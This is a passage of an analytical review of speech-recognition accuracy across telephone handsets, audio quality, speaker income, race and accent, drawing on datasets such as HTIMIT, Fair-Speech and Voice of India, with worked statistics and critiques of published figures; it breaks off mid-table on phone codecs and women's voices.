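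Reynolds designed the HTIMIT recordings to isolate the handset's effect on speech. He played TIMIT sentences from 384 people through a loudspeaker into nine telephone handsets and recorded the output directly, without a phone network. According to MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *Handset TIMIT Speech Corpus*, most of the handsets were not new, and the researchers chose two because they sounded particularly poor. The handsets are therefore good for studying variety but do not represent the average phone of their time.

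Ganapathy, Thomas and Hermansky (2008), in *Modulation frequency features for phoneme recognition in noisy speech*, trained a recogniser to identify individual speech sounds, using clean speech at 8,000 samples a second. It identified 64.9% of sounds in clean recordings and 34.4% in HTIMIT recordings, which were made through telephone handsets. Both sets of recordings had the same sampling rate, so the narrow frequency band that rate requires cannot explain the loss.

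Accuracy on nasals such as "m" and "n" fell from 80.4% to 35.4%, while accuracy on hissing sounds such as "s" and "f" fell only from 81.8% to 63.3%. The handsets therefore caused a different pattern of errors than the loss of high frequencies would suggest. Measuring the sound in a way less sensitive to such distortion raised overall accuracy through the handsets to 52.7%, so more than half of the original loss was avoidable. The loudspeaker contributed an unknown share of the loss. These figures also do not translate directly into WER, because a recogniser can use context to correct a misheard sound.

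Other handset studies from the 1990s measured speaker recognition, which identifies who is talking. In Reynolds's tests with live male speakers, the error rate averaged 6% when training and test speech came from the same handset and 30% when they came from different ones. *Handset-Dependent Background Models for Robust Text-Independent Speaker Recognition* (Heck and Weintraub, 1997) found that changing the handset type caused more errors than changing the telephone line.

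Reynolds argues that such findings carry over to speech recognition because both kinds of system use the same acoustic measurements. They may carry over, but the effect is probably smaller, because a speech recogniser is supposed to ignore the small personal details of the voice that a speaker recogniser depends on and that a different microphone can easily alter.

### Quiet audio and bad audio

A faint recording is not necessarily a bad one. When Marilign and colleagues used software to turn their Amharic recordings down by 15 decibels, the best recogniser on average still had a WER of 40.6%. A cut of that size reduces the height of the sound wave to about 18% of what it was. Each bit in a stored sample is worth about 6 decibels, so the cut uses up

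15 / 6 = 2.5 bits

of the 16 in a typical recording. That leaves 13.5, and Basu and colleagues found that Hindi recognisers coped well with as few as 10.

A microphone's own hiss, or self-noise, does not get fainter when the voice reaching it does, so a fainter voice lowers the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR), the difference in decibels between the speech and the background. Turning down a finished recording leaves the SNR unchanged because it lowers both equally. Suppose Grace's voice is 35 decibels louder than her phone's self-noise. If she holds the phone further away and her voice reaches the microphone 15 decibels quieter, the SNR falls to 20 decibels. Automatic gain control can restore the volume, but it amplifies the hiss as well.

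Noise did more harm than low volume in the Amharic tests. Faint, steady room noise raised WER to 42.7%. In the *PhyAug* experiment, WER fell as the researchers moved the loudspeaker closer to the microphones, from 75 to 15 centimetres, which they attribute to the higher SNR.

Distance may therefore matter more than the choice of phone. *ContextASR-Bench* includes meetings recorded with microphones both close to the speakers and far away. On one set of meetings, the seven recognisers made 3.7 to 4.9 times as many errors with the distant recordings, although distant microphones also pick up more of the other people in the room. If Grace holds a basic phone to her mouth, the bank might receive clearer speech from her than from Daniel, whose expensive phone is lying on a table.

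### An expensive phone in a market

Suppose Daniel calls the bank from a market and Grace calls from her quiet kitchen. The bank's speech recogniser makes more mistakes with Daniel. The noise of traders and traffic could explain the difference, so it doesn't show that his phone is worse.

More calls would not solve the problem if the two kinds of phone tend to be in different places. Imagine that these were the true error rates for the same speakers:

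| Phone | Quiet room | Market |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap | 20% | 34% |
| Expensive | 17% | 29% |

The expensive phone is better by 3 points in the quiet room and by 5 in the market. Now suppose that 80% of calls from cheap phones come from quiet rooms and 80% of calls from expensive phones come from markets:

cheap: 0.8 × 20% + 0.2 × 34% = 22.8%

expensive: 0.2 × 17% + 0.8 × 29% = 26.6%

The expensive phones now look almost 4 points worse. If the locations were swapped, the cheap phones would average 31.2% and the expensive ones 19.4%, making the handset gap look two to four times its real size. So field recordings can hide, reverse or exaggerate the effect of the handset.

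Comparing only calls with the same SNR would not properly correct for this, because researchers would be measuring the noise after the phone had processed it. If Daniel's phone removes half the market noise, his call has a better SNR because of the phone, and matching it with an equally clean call from Grace's phone would discard the benefit they wanted to measure. They would need a separate recorder beside each caller to measure the noise around them. Even then, owners of different phones might differ in how they speak, how they hold the phone and which network they use.

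### A test of price

Researchers could make a first comparison of WER and handset price without recording anything new. *End-to-end Recording Device Identification Based on Deep Representation Learning* (Zeng et al., 2022) describes TIMIT speech recorded in a nearly silent studio on 45 phones and tablets, ranging from Xiaomi's low-cost Redmi 3S to the iPhone X. Zeng and colleagues used the recordings to identify which device made each one, but someone could run a recogniser on them and compare WER with each device's launch price. Because these are studio recordings and not calls, the comparison would miss the effects of noise suppression in noisy places and of some of the processing that phones apply only during calls.

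A proper test needs several models at each price. With one cheap phone and one expensive one, a bad microphone design could look like an effect of price, as the $55 Matrix Voice shows. The number of models depends on how much phones of similar price differ from one another. Suppose their WERs typically vary by 3 points (σ) and the researchers want an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 4 points (δ) between cheap and expensive phones. At the usual 5% significance level, the number of models needed in each group is roughly

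n ≈ 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² / δ² = 2 × 7.84 × 9 / 16 ≈ 8.8

In practice that means about ten, because the formula gives a slightly low number for small samples. More sentences cannot make up for too few handset models, just as they cannot make up for too few speakers.

The smallest useful experiment would therefore use about ten basic phones and ten expensive smartphones. A loudspeaker at a fixed distance would play the same 300 sentences, recorded by a few dozen people, into each phone during an ordinary call. The researchers would do this once in silence and once with other loudspeakers playing recorded market noise at a fixed volume, to test noise suppression. Every call would use the same network, codec and recogniser. At five seconds a sentence, the 40 sessions would take about 17 hours.

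Some live speakers should then repeat part of the test, holding a few of the phones in turn. A loudspeaker does not produce the puffs of air that reach a microphone from a person's mouth, and Reynolds got noticeably different error rates from live and replayed speech. The researchers should also include a few well-used copies of the cheap models, because a new phone may sound better than one that someone has carried around a market for four years.

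## Recognition accuracy by speakers' income

Nobody has run that experiment, so the most direct evidence on whether speech recognition is less accurate for poorer people comes from comparing the word error rates (WERs) of recorded speakers grouped by income. This comparison measures the total gap but doesn't separate the effects of phone, surroundings, accent and wording.

### Fair-Speech

Most of the American evidence comes from one dataset, Fair-Speech. Meta paid 593 people in the United States to record about 26,500 voice commands for it on mobile devices (Veliche, Huang and colleagues, 2024, *Towards measuring fairness in speech recognition*). The speakers responded in their own words to broad prompts, such as how they would search for a song or make plans with friends.

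According to Meta's *Fair-speech dataset for assistant domains*, the speakers reported their own household income. The researchers sorted them into three bands and tested four recognisers, two of them Meta's own, trained on social media videos:

| Recogniser | Up to $50,000 (335 speakers) | $50,000–$100,000 (217 speakers) | Over $100,000 (41 speakers) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, 29,800 hours of training speech | 8.67% | 10.13% | 6.99% |
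| Meta, over 2 million hours | 4.95% | 4.54% | 3.07% |
| Whisper small | 7.69% | 10.94% | 5.55% |
| Whisper large-v2 | 5.40% | 6.38% | 3.62% |

All four recognisers had their lowest word error rate on affluent speakers. Whisper large-v2 made about a third fewer errors on their speech than on that of low-income speakers. But three of the four recognisers did worst on middle-income speakers. Cheap phones don't easily explain this, because middle-income people presumably own better phones than low-income people.

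The low-income band is also a poor measure of poverty. It includes more than half of the speakers, and it groups a single person with an income of $49,000 with a family of five living on $15,000.

For Meta's two models, too, whether the gap shrank or grew depends on how it is measured. The extra training data lowered WER in every income band and cut the gap between the best and worst bands from 3.1 percentage points to 1.9, but the gap grew from 31% to 38% of the worst band's WER.

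### Ratios that do not fit together

With only 41 affluent speakers, a few unusual people can shift the average. Liu and colleagues simulated groups of widely varying speakers, with no real difference between the groups. Comparing word error rates directly gave a significant difference in 43% of runs with 100 speakers and 15% of runs with 500. A regression that accounts for how difficult each speaker is to recognize kept the false positive rate at about 5%.

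Veliche and colleagues applied that regression to the results of Meta's larger model. In outline, it is

log(expected errors) = log(words spoken) + μ(income band) + r(speaker)

Here μ is the effect of the income band and r is how far an individual speaker departs from it. The difference between two bands' values of μ gives the ratio of their error rates:

| Comparison | Ratio | 95% confidence interval |
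|---|---|---|
| Middle ÷ low | 1.20 | 1.08–1.33 |
| Affluent ÷ middle | 0.72 | 0.62–0.83 |
| Affluent ÷ low | 1.14 | 0.88–1.48 |

The interval for affluent and low-income speakers includes 1, so the difference between them was not significant. The three ratios also contradict one another. If the middle band's rate is 1.20 times the low band's, and the affluent band's is 0.72 times the middle band's, then the affluent band's rate should be

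1.20 × 0.72 ≈ 0.86

times the low band's. The published figure is 1.14, which would mean that affluent speakers had more errors than low-income ones.

The paper's ratios for age groups multiply together correctly, so the method is probably not at fault. The researchers may have printed the inverse of the last ratio. Dividing 1 by 1.14 gives 0.88, close to the expected 0.86. Affluent speakers would then have had about 12% fewer errors than low-income speakers. The interval would become 0.68–1.14, which still includes 1, so the difference would remain non-significant.

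The regression also differs from the plain WERs for the same model: it estimates 20% more errors for the middle band than for the low band, while the plain WERs show 8% fewer. Both could be right. A plain WER counts every error, so a few speakers whose speech the model transcribed very badly can raise it a lot, whereas the regression estimates the rate for a typical speaker. The low band may therefore include a minority of speakers with very high error rates. Bad phones could cause this, but so could unusual voices or noisy rooms.

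### Nine newer recognisers

Ginjala and colleagues ran nine recognisers on the Fair-Speech recordings, most of them more recent:

| Recogniser | Low | Middle | Affluent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wav2Vec2-large | 30.9% | 34.4% | 30.5% |
| Whisper small | 10.6% | 13.8% | 6.4% |
| Whisper medium | 8.8% | 9.3% | 4.8% |
| Whisper large-v3 | 8.1% | 8.0% | 3.7% |
| Qwen3-ASR-0.6B | 5.2% | 7.2% | 4.2% |
| Qwen3-ASR-1.7B | 4.2% | 5.7% | 3.4% |
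| Canary-Qwen-2.5B | 6.3% | 7.5% | 3.9% |
| Granite-Speech-2B | 9.1% | 9.5% | 5.5% |
| Granite-Speech-8B | 8.0% | 8.6% | 5.1% |

Affluent speakers had the lowest word error rate (WER) with all nine recognisers, and middle-income speakers had the highest with eight. The WER gap between low-income and affluent speakers depended heavily on the recogniser, at 4.4 points with Whisper large-v3 but only 0.8 points with Qwen3-ASR-1.7B. If cheap phones cause the gap, choosing a better recogniser removes most of it.

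Both studies tested Whisper small on the same recordings but got quite different figures, 7.69% and 10.6% for the low band. The difference must come from how each team ran the recogniser or standardised the text. The order of the bands was the same in both studies.

Agreement among nine recognisers is weaker support than it looks, because all nine heard the same 41 affluent people. If those people happened to speak unusually clearly, every recogniser would favour them. A rough calculation shows how large a gap the dataset could reliably detect. With the 15-point spread between speakers that Herron and colleagues estimate from Fair-Speech, the uncertainty in the difference between the affluent and low bands is

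15 × √(1/41 + 1/335) ≈ 2.5 points

A gap has to be about 2.8 times its standard error, or 7 points, to have an 80% chance of being detected at the usual significance level. None of the nine gaps between these two income bands is that large. The 15-point figure comes from older recognisers. Accuracy probably varies less between speakers with the best current ones, so smaller gaps might be detectable.

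Ginjala and colleagues also mistakenly say that all Fair-Speech speakers read the same sentences, and conclude that vocabulary cannot explain any difference in WER. The dataset's creators say that participants provided their own commands, and Meta calls the commands "unscripted". Vocabulary could therefore explain some of the differences in the table, since one speaker may have asked for a famous song and another for an obscure local band, whose name would be harder to recognise on any phone.

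Herron and colleagues partly checked for this by counting how many of each speaker's words were missing from a standard English dictionary. The count varied little between the larger groups, which makes a big difference in vocabulary less likely, though a song title can be hard to recognise even if every word in it is in the dictionary.

### Looking for the equipment

Herron and colleagues name Fair-Speech's low-income group as an example of people whose recordings are more likely to be affected by background noise or old equipment. To test whether income itself made a difference, they discarded every recording with a signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) below 10 decibels, along with extreme outliers, and compared speakers who differed in income but matched in age, gender, ethnicity and first language. They found no broad effect of income across three recognisers.

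Differences in the makeup of the income bands probably explain the odd result for the middle band. People aged 31 to 45 also had a strangely high WER in the raw data, with no obvious reason in their voices, but the difference disappeared when the researchers compared matched speakers. The income bands may similarly differ in, for example, their shares of Black speakers, for whom WER was higher with every recogniser.

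But discarding noisy recordings may also remove much of the effect of cheap phones on accuracy. The test therefore suggests that income makes little difference to accuracy among people with reasonably clean recordings, and does not show whether it matters for people with noisier ones.

It is also a weak test of the affluent band. Four age groups, two genders and seven ethnic groups make 56 combinations, without counting first language. That is more than the number of affluent speakers, so many comparisons must have relied on one or two people or been impossible.

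A simple extension would be to calculate the accuracy gap between income groups with and without the noisy recordings. If the gap shrank without them, recording quality would be a likely cause. The researchers would still have to separate the effect of a poor microphone from that of a crowded home, and the dataset doesn't record which phone each speaker used.

### Cheap smartphones in India

A much larger study found almost no income gap. For *Voice of India*, Bhogale, Dhir and colleagues (2026) collected 536 hours of unscripted conversation from 36,691 people in 15 languages. Contributors often used low-end smartphones and unstable internet connections. The researchers call the conversations telephonic, but contributors recorded them on an online platform, so the speech did not cross an ordinary phone line.

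WER differed little between income groups and was slightly higher for higher-income speakers. The researchers suggest this is because these speakers mix more English into their speech. For two of the most accurate systems, Gemini 3 Pro and Sarvam Audio, WER varied by less than 2% across income groups.

Audio quality made a much bigger difference. The researchers used software to estimate how good each recording would sound to a listener. Gemini 3 Pro's WER was 13.4% on the best-sounding quarter of the recordings and 23.4% on the worst-sounding quarter.

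These results seem to conflict with each other if poorer people have worse phones, but they need not. Suppose that 35% of low-income speech falls in the worst quarter and 15% in the best, that the shares are reversed for high-income speech, and that the two middle quarters are equally common in both. The income gap from audio quality alone would be

(0.35 − 0.15) × (23.4 − 13.4) = 2 points

Even a strong link between income and audio quality would therefore produce only a small gap in accuracy, and slightly more recognition errors when richer speakers mix in English could cancel it. Bhogale and colleagues could check this by publishing audio quality by income. Their paper lists device type among the factors it analyses but gives no results by device.

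The sample probably also leaves out the people most likely to rely on ordinary calls. The researchers recruited through Josh Talks, an online community, so contributors needed an internet connection and a phone that could run the recording platform, which excluded anyone with only a feature phone.

Whether noisy recordings create an income gap also depends on the recogniser. *Vaani Benchmark V1.0* (Pulikodan, Basu and colleagues, 2026) tested ten systems on spontaneous Hindi from 1,062 speakers, recorded through a mobile app. Whisper large-v3's word error rate (WER) was 34.1 points higher on recordings with a signal-to-noise ratio below 5 decibels than on those above 25. For IndicConformer, a recogniser built for Indian languages, the difference was only 3.7 points. If poorer speakers' recordings are noisier, Whisper would be much less accurate for them and IndicConformer only slightly less.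 The speakers varied in socio-economic status and recording device, but the researchers did not break down WER by either.

### Earlier studies of class and neighbourhood

Older studies found larger gaps, though none of them measured income directly. *ASR4REAL* (Riviere, Copet and Synnaeve, 2021) tested ten recognisers on conversations with African American speakers from different social classes. All ten were more accurate for the higher-class group. The best had a median WER of 25.2% for that group and 43.9% for the lower-class group, while Google's commercial system had 29.1% and 49.7%. Since all the speakers were African American, ethnicity alone cannot explain the gap. Dialect may well explain it, but the study did not control for recording equipment.

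Amazon's study *Toward Fairness in Speech Recognition* (Dheram, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) looked for accuracy gaps among users of its voice assistant. The researchers did not know individual users' backgrounds, so they used approximate ZIP codes and US census data. For each census category, they identified ZIP codes where at least 75% of residents belonged to it, then chose the category for which the recogniser performed worst. In that category's 431 ZIP codes, out of 41,696, the word error rate (WER) was 56.3% higher in relative terms than elsewhere.

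The researchers never name the category. It could be an income level, but their discussion of accents and language varieties suggests something else. Picking the worst of many categories also tends to make the gap look larger than it would in new data.

Equipment probably doesn't explain the gap. People were talking to the assistant across a room, so they were probably using Amazon's own devices or similar ones. The researchers also compared the two groups' signal-to-noise ratios to rule those out as a cause. Human transcribers had trouble with the same speech. All three disagreed on 26.2% of utterances from the worse-served areas, compared with 16.9% elsewhere.

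The team tried two remedies. The first raised these areas' share of the training speech from 0.8% to 9%, using transcripts from a stronger model. The second gave the recogniser an extra input that marked which group of ZIP codes each utterance came from.

| Training | WER in the worse-served areas | WER elsewhere | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | – | – | 56.3% |
| More speech from these areas | 5% lower | 1.6% higher | 46.2% |
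| Extra input for the area | 10% lower | 1.6% higher | 38.5% |
| Both | 9% lower | 1.6% higher | 40.0% |

Combining the two did not help further. A likely reason is that an address is a poor guide to how someone speaks. When the researchers trained a program to identify the worse-served group by sound, it classified only 40% of the utterances from that group's ZIP codes as typical of the group.

Differences in how people speak can apparently produce a class gap in recognition accuracy, even without differences in equipment. In *Classist Tools*, Cercas Curry, Talat and colleagues (2024) labelled 19 films and television shows by the class, ethnicity and region of their main characters, then compared three recognisers' output with the subtitles. For American shows, word error rates were lower for higher-class characters and for white characters. Professional sound crews recorded all of this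 speech, so cheap microphones are an unlikely cause.

The evidence is still thin. The researchers could not separate the characters' lines, so they scored whole episodes. Only one American show, *Arrested Development*, is labelled solely as upper class, and its low WER could reflect its sound mix or its actors' delivery as much as its characters' class. The actors are also imitating accents, and a script may exaggerate how poor people talk.

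### What the datasets record

None of these studies reports WER by income and handset together, and none used ordinary phone calls:

| Data | Income or class | Handset | Connection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fair-Speech | Household income in three bands | Mobile device, model not labelled | Recorded on the device |
| Voice of India | Income groups | Often a low-end smartphone, no results by device | Online platform |
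| Vaani Benchmark | Varied, no results by status | Varied, no results by device | Recorded in an app |
| Amazon's ZIP codes | Unnamed census category | Voice assistant | Internet |
| *Classist Tools* | Characters' class | Professional equipment | None |

The direct evidence on income is therefore not evidence about the channel gap. It also tends to exclude the worst audio. Meta did not transcribe unintelligible recordings, and Bhogale and colleagues removed segments that sounded poor. Such exclusions are a normal way to make a dataset reliable, but if bad phones are concentrated among poor people, the exclusions make the income gap look smaller than it is.

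The larger Indian project from which the Vaani benchmark comes collected the data needed to separate the effects of income and handset. *VAANI* (Pulikodan, Singh and colleagues, 2026) describes recording 158,441 people in 165 districts. The project collected each speaker's self-reported socio-economic status and the brand and model of the phone, but it lists neither the status nor the phone details among the fields released with the recordings.

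People have transcribed 2,043 hours of this speech. No speaker could contribute more than 15 minutes, so the transcribed part must include at least

2,043 / 0.25 ≈ 8,200 speakers

With the unreleased fields, the project's researchers could compare rich and poor speakers who used the same phone model, and speakers of similar status who used different models. They would need to compare speakers within each language and district, because both affect WER and may be correlated with income. If some speakers recorded on a local coordinator's phone, their recordings would be especially useful, because the phone would not depend on the speaker's income. These comparisons would come close to the swap between Grace and Daniel, but without the phone line. However, the project checked a sample of each person's speech before accepting them, so the analysis would probably still underestimate how much the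 worst phones reduce accuracy.

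## Whether poor audio widens the gaps between groups of speakers

Poor audio could produce a gap between groups of speakers in two ways. One group's recordings may be worse than another's, so that a difference in microphones looks like an effect of race or accent. Or the same bad line may reduce accuracy more for one group than for another. Researchers have looked for unequal recordings mainly in American interviews, and for unequal effects of the same bad audio mainly by adding noise and gaps to clear speech.

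### Black and white speakers in five American systems

In *Racial disparities in automated speech recognition*, Koenecke, Nam and colleagues (2020) tested recognisers from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft on interviews with 73 Black and 42 white Americans. They cut the interviews into extracts averaging 17 seconds and matched the two groups' extracts by length and by the speaker's age and sex, which left 2,141 from each group. The average word error rate across the five systems was 35% for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers. More than half the words were wrong in 23% of the Black speakers' extracts, compared with 1.6% of the white speakers'.

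The interviews came from five places, and one of them used older equipment:

| Place | Speakers | Recording | Median WER | Dialect features per 100 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Princeville, North Carolina | 21 Black | Cassette, 2004 | 38% | 19 |
| Washington, DC | 39 Black | Digital, 2016 | 31% | 9 |
| Rochester, New York | 13 Black | Digital, 2016 | 20% | 5 |
| Sacramento, California | 17 white | Digital, 2014 | 18% | – |
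| Humboldt County, California | 25 white | Digital, 2017 | 15% | – |

For the last column, a linguist listened to 150 of the Black speakers' extracts and counted pronunciations and grammar typical of African American English, such as "he a pastor" for "he's a pastor". WER rose with the number of these features. But Princeville had both the strongest dialect and the only cassette recordings, so either could explain its high WER.

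Koenecke and colleagues disclose the cassettes and think they are unlikely to affect the main result. A rough calculation supports them. Weighting each place's median by its number of speakers gives about 31% for Black speakers and 16% for white speakers, a gap of 15 points. Without Princeville, the gap is 12 points. The cassettes can therefore account for at most about a fifth of the gap, and probably less, because leaving out Princeville also removes the strongest dialect.

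The researchers also compared 206 short phrases, such as "and then a lot of the", that Black and white speakers of the same sex and similar age had said in identical words. Microsoft's system, the most accurate, had a WER of 13% for Black speakers and 7% for white speakers, and the other four showed similar ratios. Koenecke and colleagues conclude that the systems have trouble with pronunciation and rhythm. The test rules out vocabulary and grammar as the cause for these phrases, but not the microphone, because the two speakers of each phrase used different equipment in different rooms.

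Some errors depend on grammar, which a better microphone cannot change. African American English uses "be" for habits, so "she be working" means she usually works. *Understanding Racial Disparities in Automatic Speech Recognition* (2020) examined how two recognisers handled this "be" and the words around it in over 100 hours of speech. With statistical controls for noise, the paper attributes part of the racial gap in accuracy to this use of "be".

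### The Princeville tapes

In *Reexamining Racial Disparities in Automatic Speech Recognition Performance*, Li, Cohen and Pakhomov (2024) ran Whisper on single utterances from a later edition of the same collection of African American interviews. WER was 56% for the Princeville tapes and between 25% and 27% for two sets of digital recordings from Georgia. They then tested Whisper on 316 utterances from a documentary, recorded with professional equipment, in which Black residents of Princeville talk about everyday subjects. WER was 29.3%, about half the figure for the tapes.

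If people from the same town speak alike, most of the difference between the film and the tapes must come from the recording. Recording quality is then a confounder, because it affects WER and differs between the groups but isn't what the researchers set out to measure. It doesn't have to differ much to mislead them. In simulations by Liu and colleagues, a nuisance factor that affected 70% of one group's utterances and 30% of the other's produced a false gap in 30% of runs. A split of 60% to 40% still produced one in 12%.

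The film is an imperfect comparison, though. It features different people, who may speak more carefully on camera, and film-makers tend to keep the clearest answers. It is also on YouTube, so it may have been in Whisper's training data, which includes audio gathered from the internet.

Results on whole interviews, which include the interviewer's speech, suggest that tape itself was not the main problem:

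| Interviews | Recording | Whisper's WER |
|---|---|---|
| Princeville | Tape | 33.2% |
| Lower East Side, New York City | Digital, no separate microphone for the interviewee | 26.6% |
| Washington, older set | Tape | 22.1% |
| Atlanta | Digital | 21.1% |
| Washington, newer set | Digital | 19.8% |
| Valdosta, Georgia | Digital | 19.1% |
| Rochester | Digital | 13.7% |

The two Washington sets are only 2.3 points apart, although one is on tape. Recognition was worse on the digital New York City interviews than on the Washington tapes, perhaps because the microphone was further from the speaker. When Li and colleagues cut the interviews into single utterances, however, they found the older Washington set considerably harder than most digital sets. Bad audio may do more harm when the recogniser has less context.

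Fine-tuning on the interviews lowered average WER on them from 34.4% to 27.2%, but raised WER on the Princeville film from 29% to 82%. A recogniser that had learned the dialect should have done better on the film, so this one may have adapted to the sound of the interviews instead. An increase that large could also mean that something went wrong in the test.

Li and colleagues had no similar tapes of white speakers, so they cannot say how much of the racial gap comes from recording quality. They also found that the wording in the Princeville recordings differed more from the other sets than those sets differed from one another. These recordings are therefore unusual in both wording and sound quality, and the experiment shows only that sound quality matters.

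### Controlling for noise

Fair-Speech allows a better test because all its speakers recorded voice commands on mobile devices. In *Temporal Taxation Compounds Under Post-Training Compression of Whisper Models*, Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and colleagues (2026) estimated each recording's signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) and fitted a straight line relating it to WER. After subtracting the part of WER that the line predicted, they found that ethnicity still explained some of the remainder for all 34 versions of Whisper tested. The adjustment also increased the ratio between the worst- and best-served groups by 15% on average.

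The result of 34 out of 34 is weaker evidence than it seems, because every test used the same 593 speakers and recognisers from the same family. The tests in effect repeat one result. They also appear to treat utterances as independent, although each speaker contributed about 45, and this makes chance differences between speakers look more reliable than they are.

The wider ratio is hard to interpret. It may mean that Black speakers, who had the highest WER, had slightly cleaner recordings than the group with the lowest WER. But subtracting the same amount from both groups' WERs can also widen the ratio. If two groups have WERs of 10% and 5%, and noise accounts for 1 point of each, removing the noise leaves 9% and 4%, and the ratio rises from 2 to 2.25.

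SNR is also only a partial measure of audio quality, because it doesn't measure damage to the speech itself. An ordinary phone call from a silent room has an excellent SNR, even though the line has removed the upper frequencies. Aggressive noise suppression in a phone can raise the SNR while erasing weak consonants. Ginjala and colleagues say their control would miss room echo and distortion. They considered a further check using software that estimates how good a recording sounds, but did not complete it in time.

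Herron and colleagues reached a similar result on Fair-Speech with the filtering and matching they used to test the effect of income. In the raw data, men had about twice the WER of women. That difference faded after matching, partly because more of the men than the women were Black. Black speakers still had a higher WER with all three recognisers. Among native English speakers, they had a higher WER than every other ethnic group.

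In the earlier experiments by Ginjala and colleagues, Qwen3-ASR-1.7B had a WER of 8.5% for Black speakers and 2.8% for white speakers, a gap of 5.7 points. When the researchers added noise as loud as the speech to every Fair-Speech recording, the overall WER rose by only 2.7 points, and strong echo raised it by 0.3. Most of the original recordings are less noisy than these test versions, with an SNR above 10 decibels, so ordinary differences in noise or echo can hardly account for the gap. Muffled microphones could still explain it, since nobody tested for them.

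Large accent gaps also appear in fairly clean recordings. In *Connecting the Dots* (October 2026), Metzger, Srivastava and colleagues tested 16 recognisers from 2021 to 2025 on eight sets of English recordings. They had listened to samples and rejected collections with too much noisy or unintelligible speech. In each set, they compared a standard accent, usually mainstream American, with the accent that had the highest average word error rate. The gap averaged between 9 and 26 points, and it shrank reliably over time in only two of the eight sets. Choosing the worst accent makes the gap look large, and recording equipment may still differ within the sets, but a large accent gap clearly doesn't require poor audio.

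### How a bad line can make a ratio look fairer

A max/min ratio can improve simply because every group has a high WER, even if the line costs each of them the same accuracy. Suppose two groups have WERs of 5% and 10% on clear audio, and a bad line adds 30 points to both:

clear audio: 10 / 5 = 2

bad line: 40 / 35 ≈ 1.14

The ratio falls, although the gap is still 5 points. Adding the same number of points to both groups' WERs always moves the ratio towards 1. For the ratio to stay at 2, the second group's WER would have to rise to 70%.

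The ratio of correct words gives the opposite impression, that the bad line has made the service slightly less equal. If we ignore inserted words, the groups start with 95% and 90% of words correct, a ratio of 1.06, and end with 65% and 60%, a ratio of 1.08.

A falling ratio of error rates is therefore weak evidence that degraded audio has reduced inequality. A rising ratio is more informative, because if error rates rise for both groups and the ratio still goes up, the gap in percentage points must have grown too.

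### Noise, echo, missing pieces and silence

In the same experiments, Ginjala and colleagues ran nine recognisers on Fair-Speech and on the read sentences of Common Voice. They degraded every recording in four ways, at three levels each. They added background noise, added room echo, erased several short pieces of the recording (masking), or inserted a stretch of silence at a random point. The severest levels had very different effects on overall WER in Fair-Speech:

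| Condition | Qwen3-ASR-1.7B | Whisper large-v3 |
|---|---|---|
| Original recordings | 4.7% | 7.8% |
| Echo that takes 1 second to die away | 5.0% | 8.4% |
| Noise as loud as the speech | 7.4% | 12.1% |
| 30% of the recording erased | 33.9% | 36.8% |

With 30% of each recording erased, the WER ratio between ethnic groups fell for all nine recognisers, to between 36% and 79% of its original value. This is unsurprising given the arithmetic above. For example, if Qwen3-ASR-1.7B's WER had risen to 30% for the best-served group and 35.7% for the worst-served group, the gap would have stayed at its original 5.7 points, but the ratio would have dropped from 3 to about 1.2. The ratios alone cannot show whether the gap in points shrank, stayed the same or grew.

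Noise widened the gaps between accents in Common Voice for Qwen3-ASR-1.7B. With noise 10 decibels quieter than the speech, the model's max/min WER ratio across accents rose from 1.82 to 2.96. Its WER rose from 7.8% to 11.3% for Indian speakers but fell from 4.6% to 3.9% for Canadians, so the gap between these two groups more than doubled, from 3.2 to 7.4 percentage points.

Noise is unlikely to have helped anyone, so the Canadian improvement is probably chance. The next edition of Common Voice has only 116 Canadian test recordings, and the edition used here probably had about as many. If the Canadian WER had stayed at 4.6%, the ratio of Indian to Canadian WER would have been 2.5 instead of 2.9, so most of the widening would remain. The widening is notable because this recogniser had the smallest relative accent gap on clear speech. A company that tested only clear recordings would have expected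 it to be about equally accurate across accents.

Adding silence equal to a quarter of each recording's length produced the largest change. For Whisper small, the ratio of the highest to the lowest WER across accents rose by a factor of 4.64, from 3.2 to 15. WER rose from 20% to roughly 85% for speakers with African accents but hardly changed for Canadians.

The cause was hallucination. Whisper sometimes fills a silence with invented text and can get stuck repeating a phrase hundreds of times. A few such transcripts can dominate a small group's average. The next edition of Common Voice has only 53 recordings with African accents. If each has ten words, which is a guess, the total is 530 words, and a rise in the error rate from 20% to 85% means about 340 extra errors. Two or three such transcripts could account for all of them. Longer silences raised the ratio by a factor of only about 1.1.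 Ginjala and colleagues suggest that mild silence crosses a threshold for certain accents, but with so few recordings, chance is at least as likely an explanation.

Silence didn't always hurt the group that was already worst off. Whisper large-v3 was unusually prone to hallucinate on clear recordings of Indian accents. For example, it turned "grow sea monkeys" into "go and see what happens". Adding silence equal to 75% of each recording's length lowered its word error rate for Indian speakers from 19.2% to 14.5%, apparently by interrupting the hallucinations, but raised it for speakers from England from 7.7% to 30.4%. The ratio between accents rose by a factor of 1.38, but the extra errors affected different speakers.

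These results are somewhat relevant to phone services. When a caller goes silent for a long time to look for an account number, Whisper may transcribe words that nobody said. The erased pieces of audio resemble lost packets, though a phone network usually fills such gaps.

But the experiments left out the most typical features of a phone call. The researchers used no phone codec, and they excluded filtering because others had already studied its effect on recognisers in general. They also applied each kind of damage separately, whereas a call from a market may combine a narrow band, a codec, noise and lost packets. So the study doesn't show whether an ordinary phone line widens the gaps between ethnic groups or accents.

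Someone could find out fairly cheaply by passing Fair-Speech and Common Voice through software versions of G.711 and AMR and running the same nine recognisers again. The regression that Liu and colleagues developed would need two more terms:

log(expected errors) = log(words spoken) + μ(group) + γ(line) + δ(group, line) + r(speaker)

The new terms are γ, the effect of the phone line on everyone, and δ, any extra effect on one group. If δ is zero, the line multiplies every group's errors by the same factor. The researchers would still have to publish the gaps in points. In the example above, both groups lost 30 points, but the bad line multiplied the better-served group's errors by seven and the other group's by four, so the better-served group would appear more affected under this model.

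### Phone codecs and women's voices

The closest evidence on phone lines concerns sound quality. Altwlkany and colleagues passed TIMIT recordings of 630 American speakers through 12 combinations of codec and data rate. They estimated the sound quality of each result with the same software they used to compare G.711 and Opus. The estimates were lower for women than for men with every codec, and the difference was largest for the codecs of the public telephone network.

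They express the difference as Cohen's d, which is the gap between two averages divided by the typical spread within each group:

| Codec | Data rate | Cohen's d, men above women |
|---|---|---|
| G.711, μ-law | 64 kbit/s | 1.24 |
| G.711, A-law | 64 kbit/s | 1.18 |
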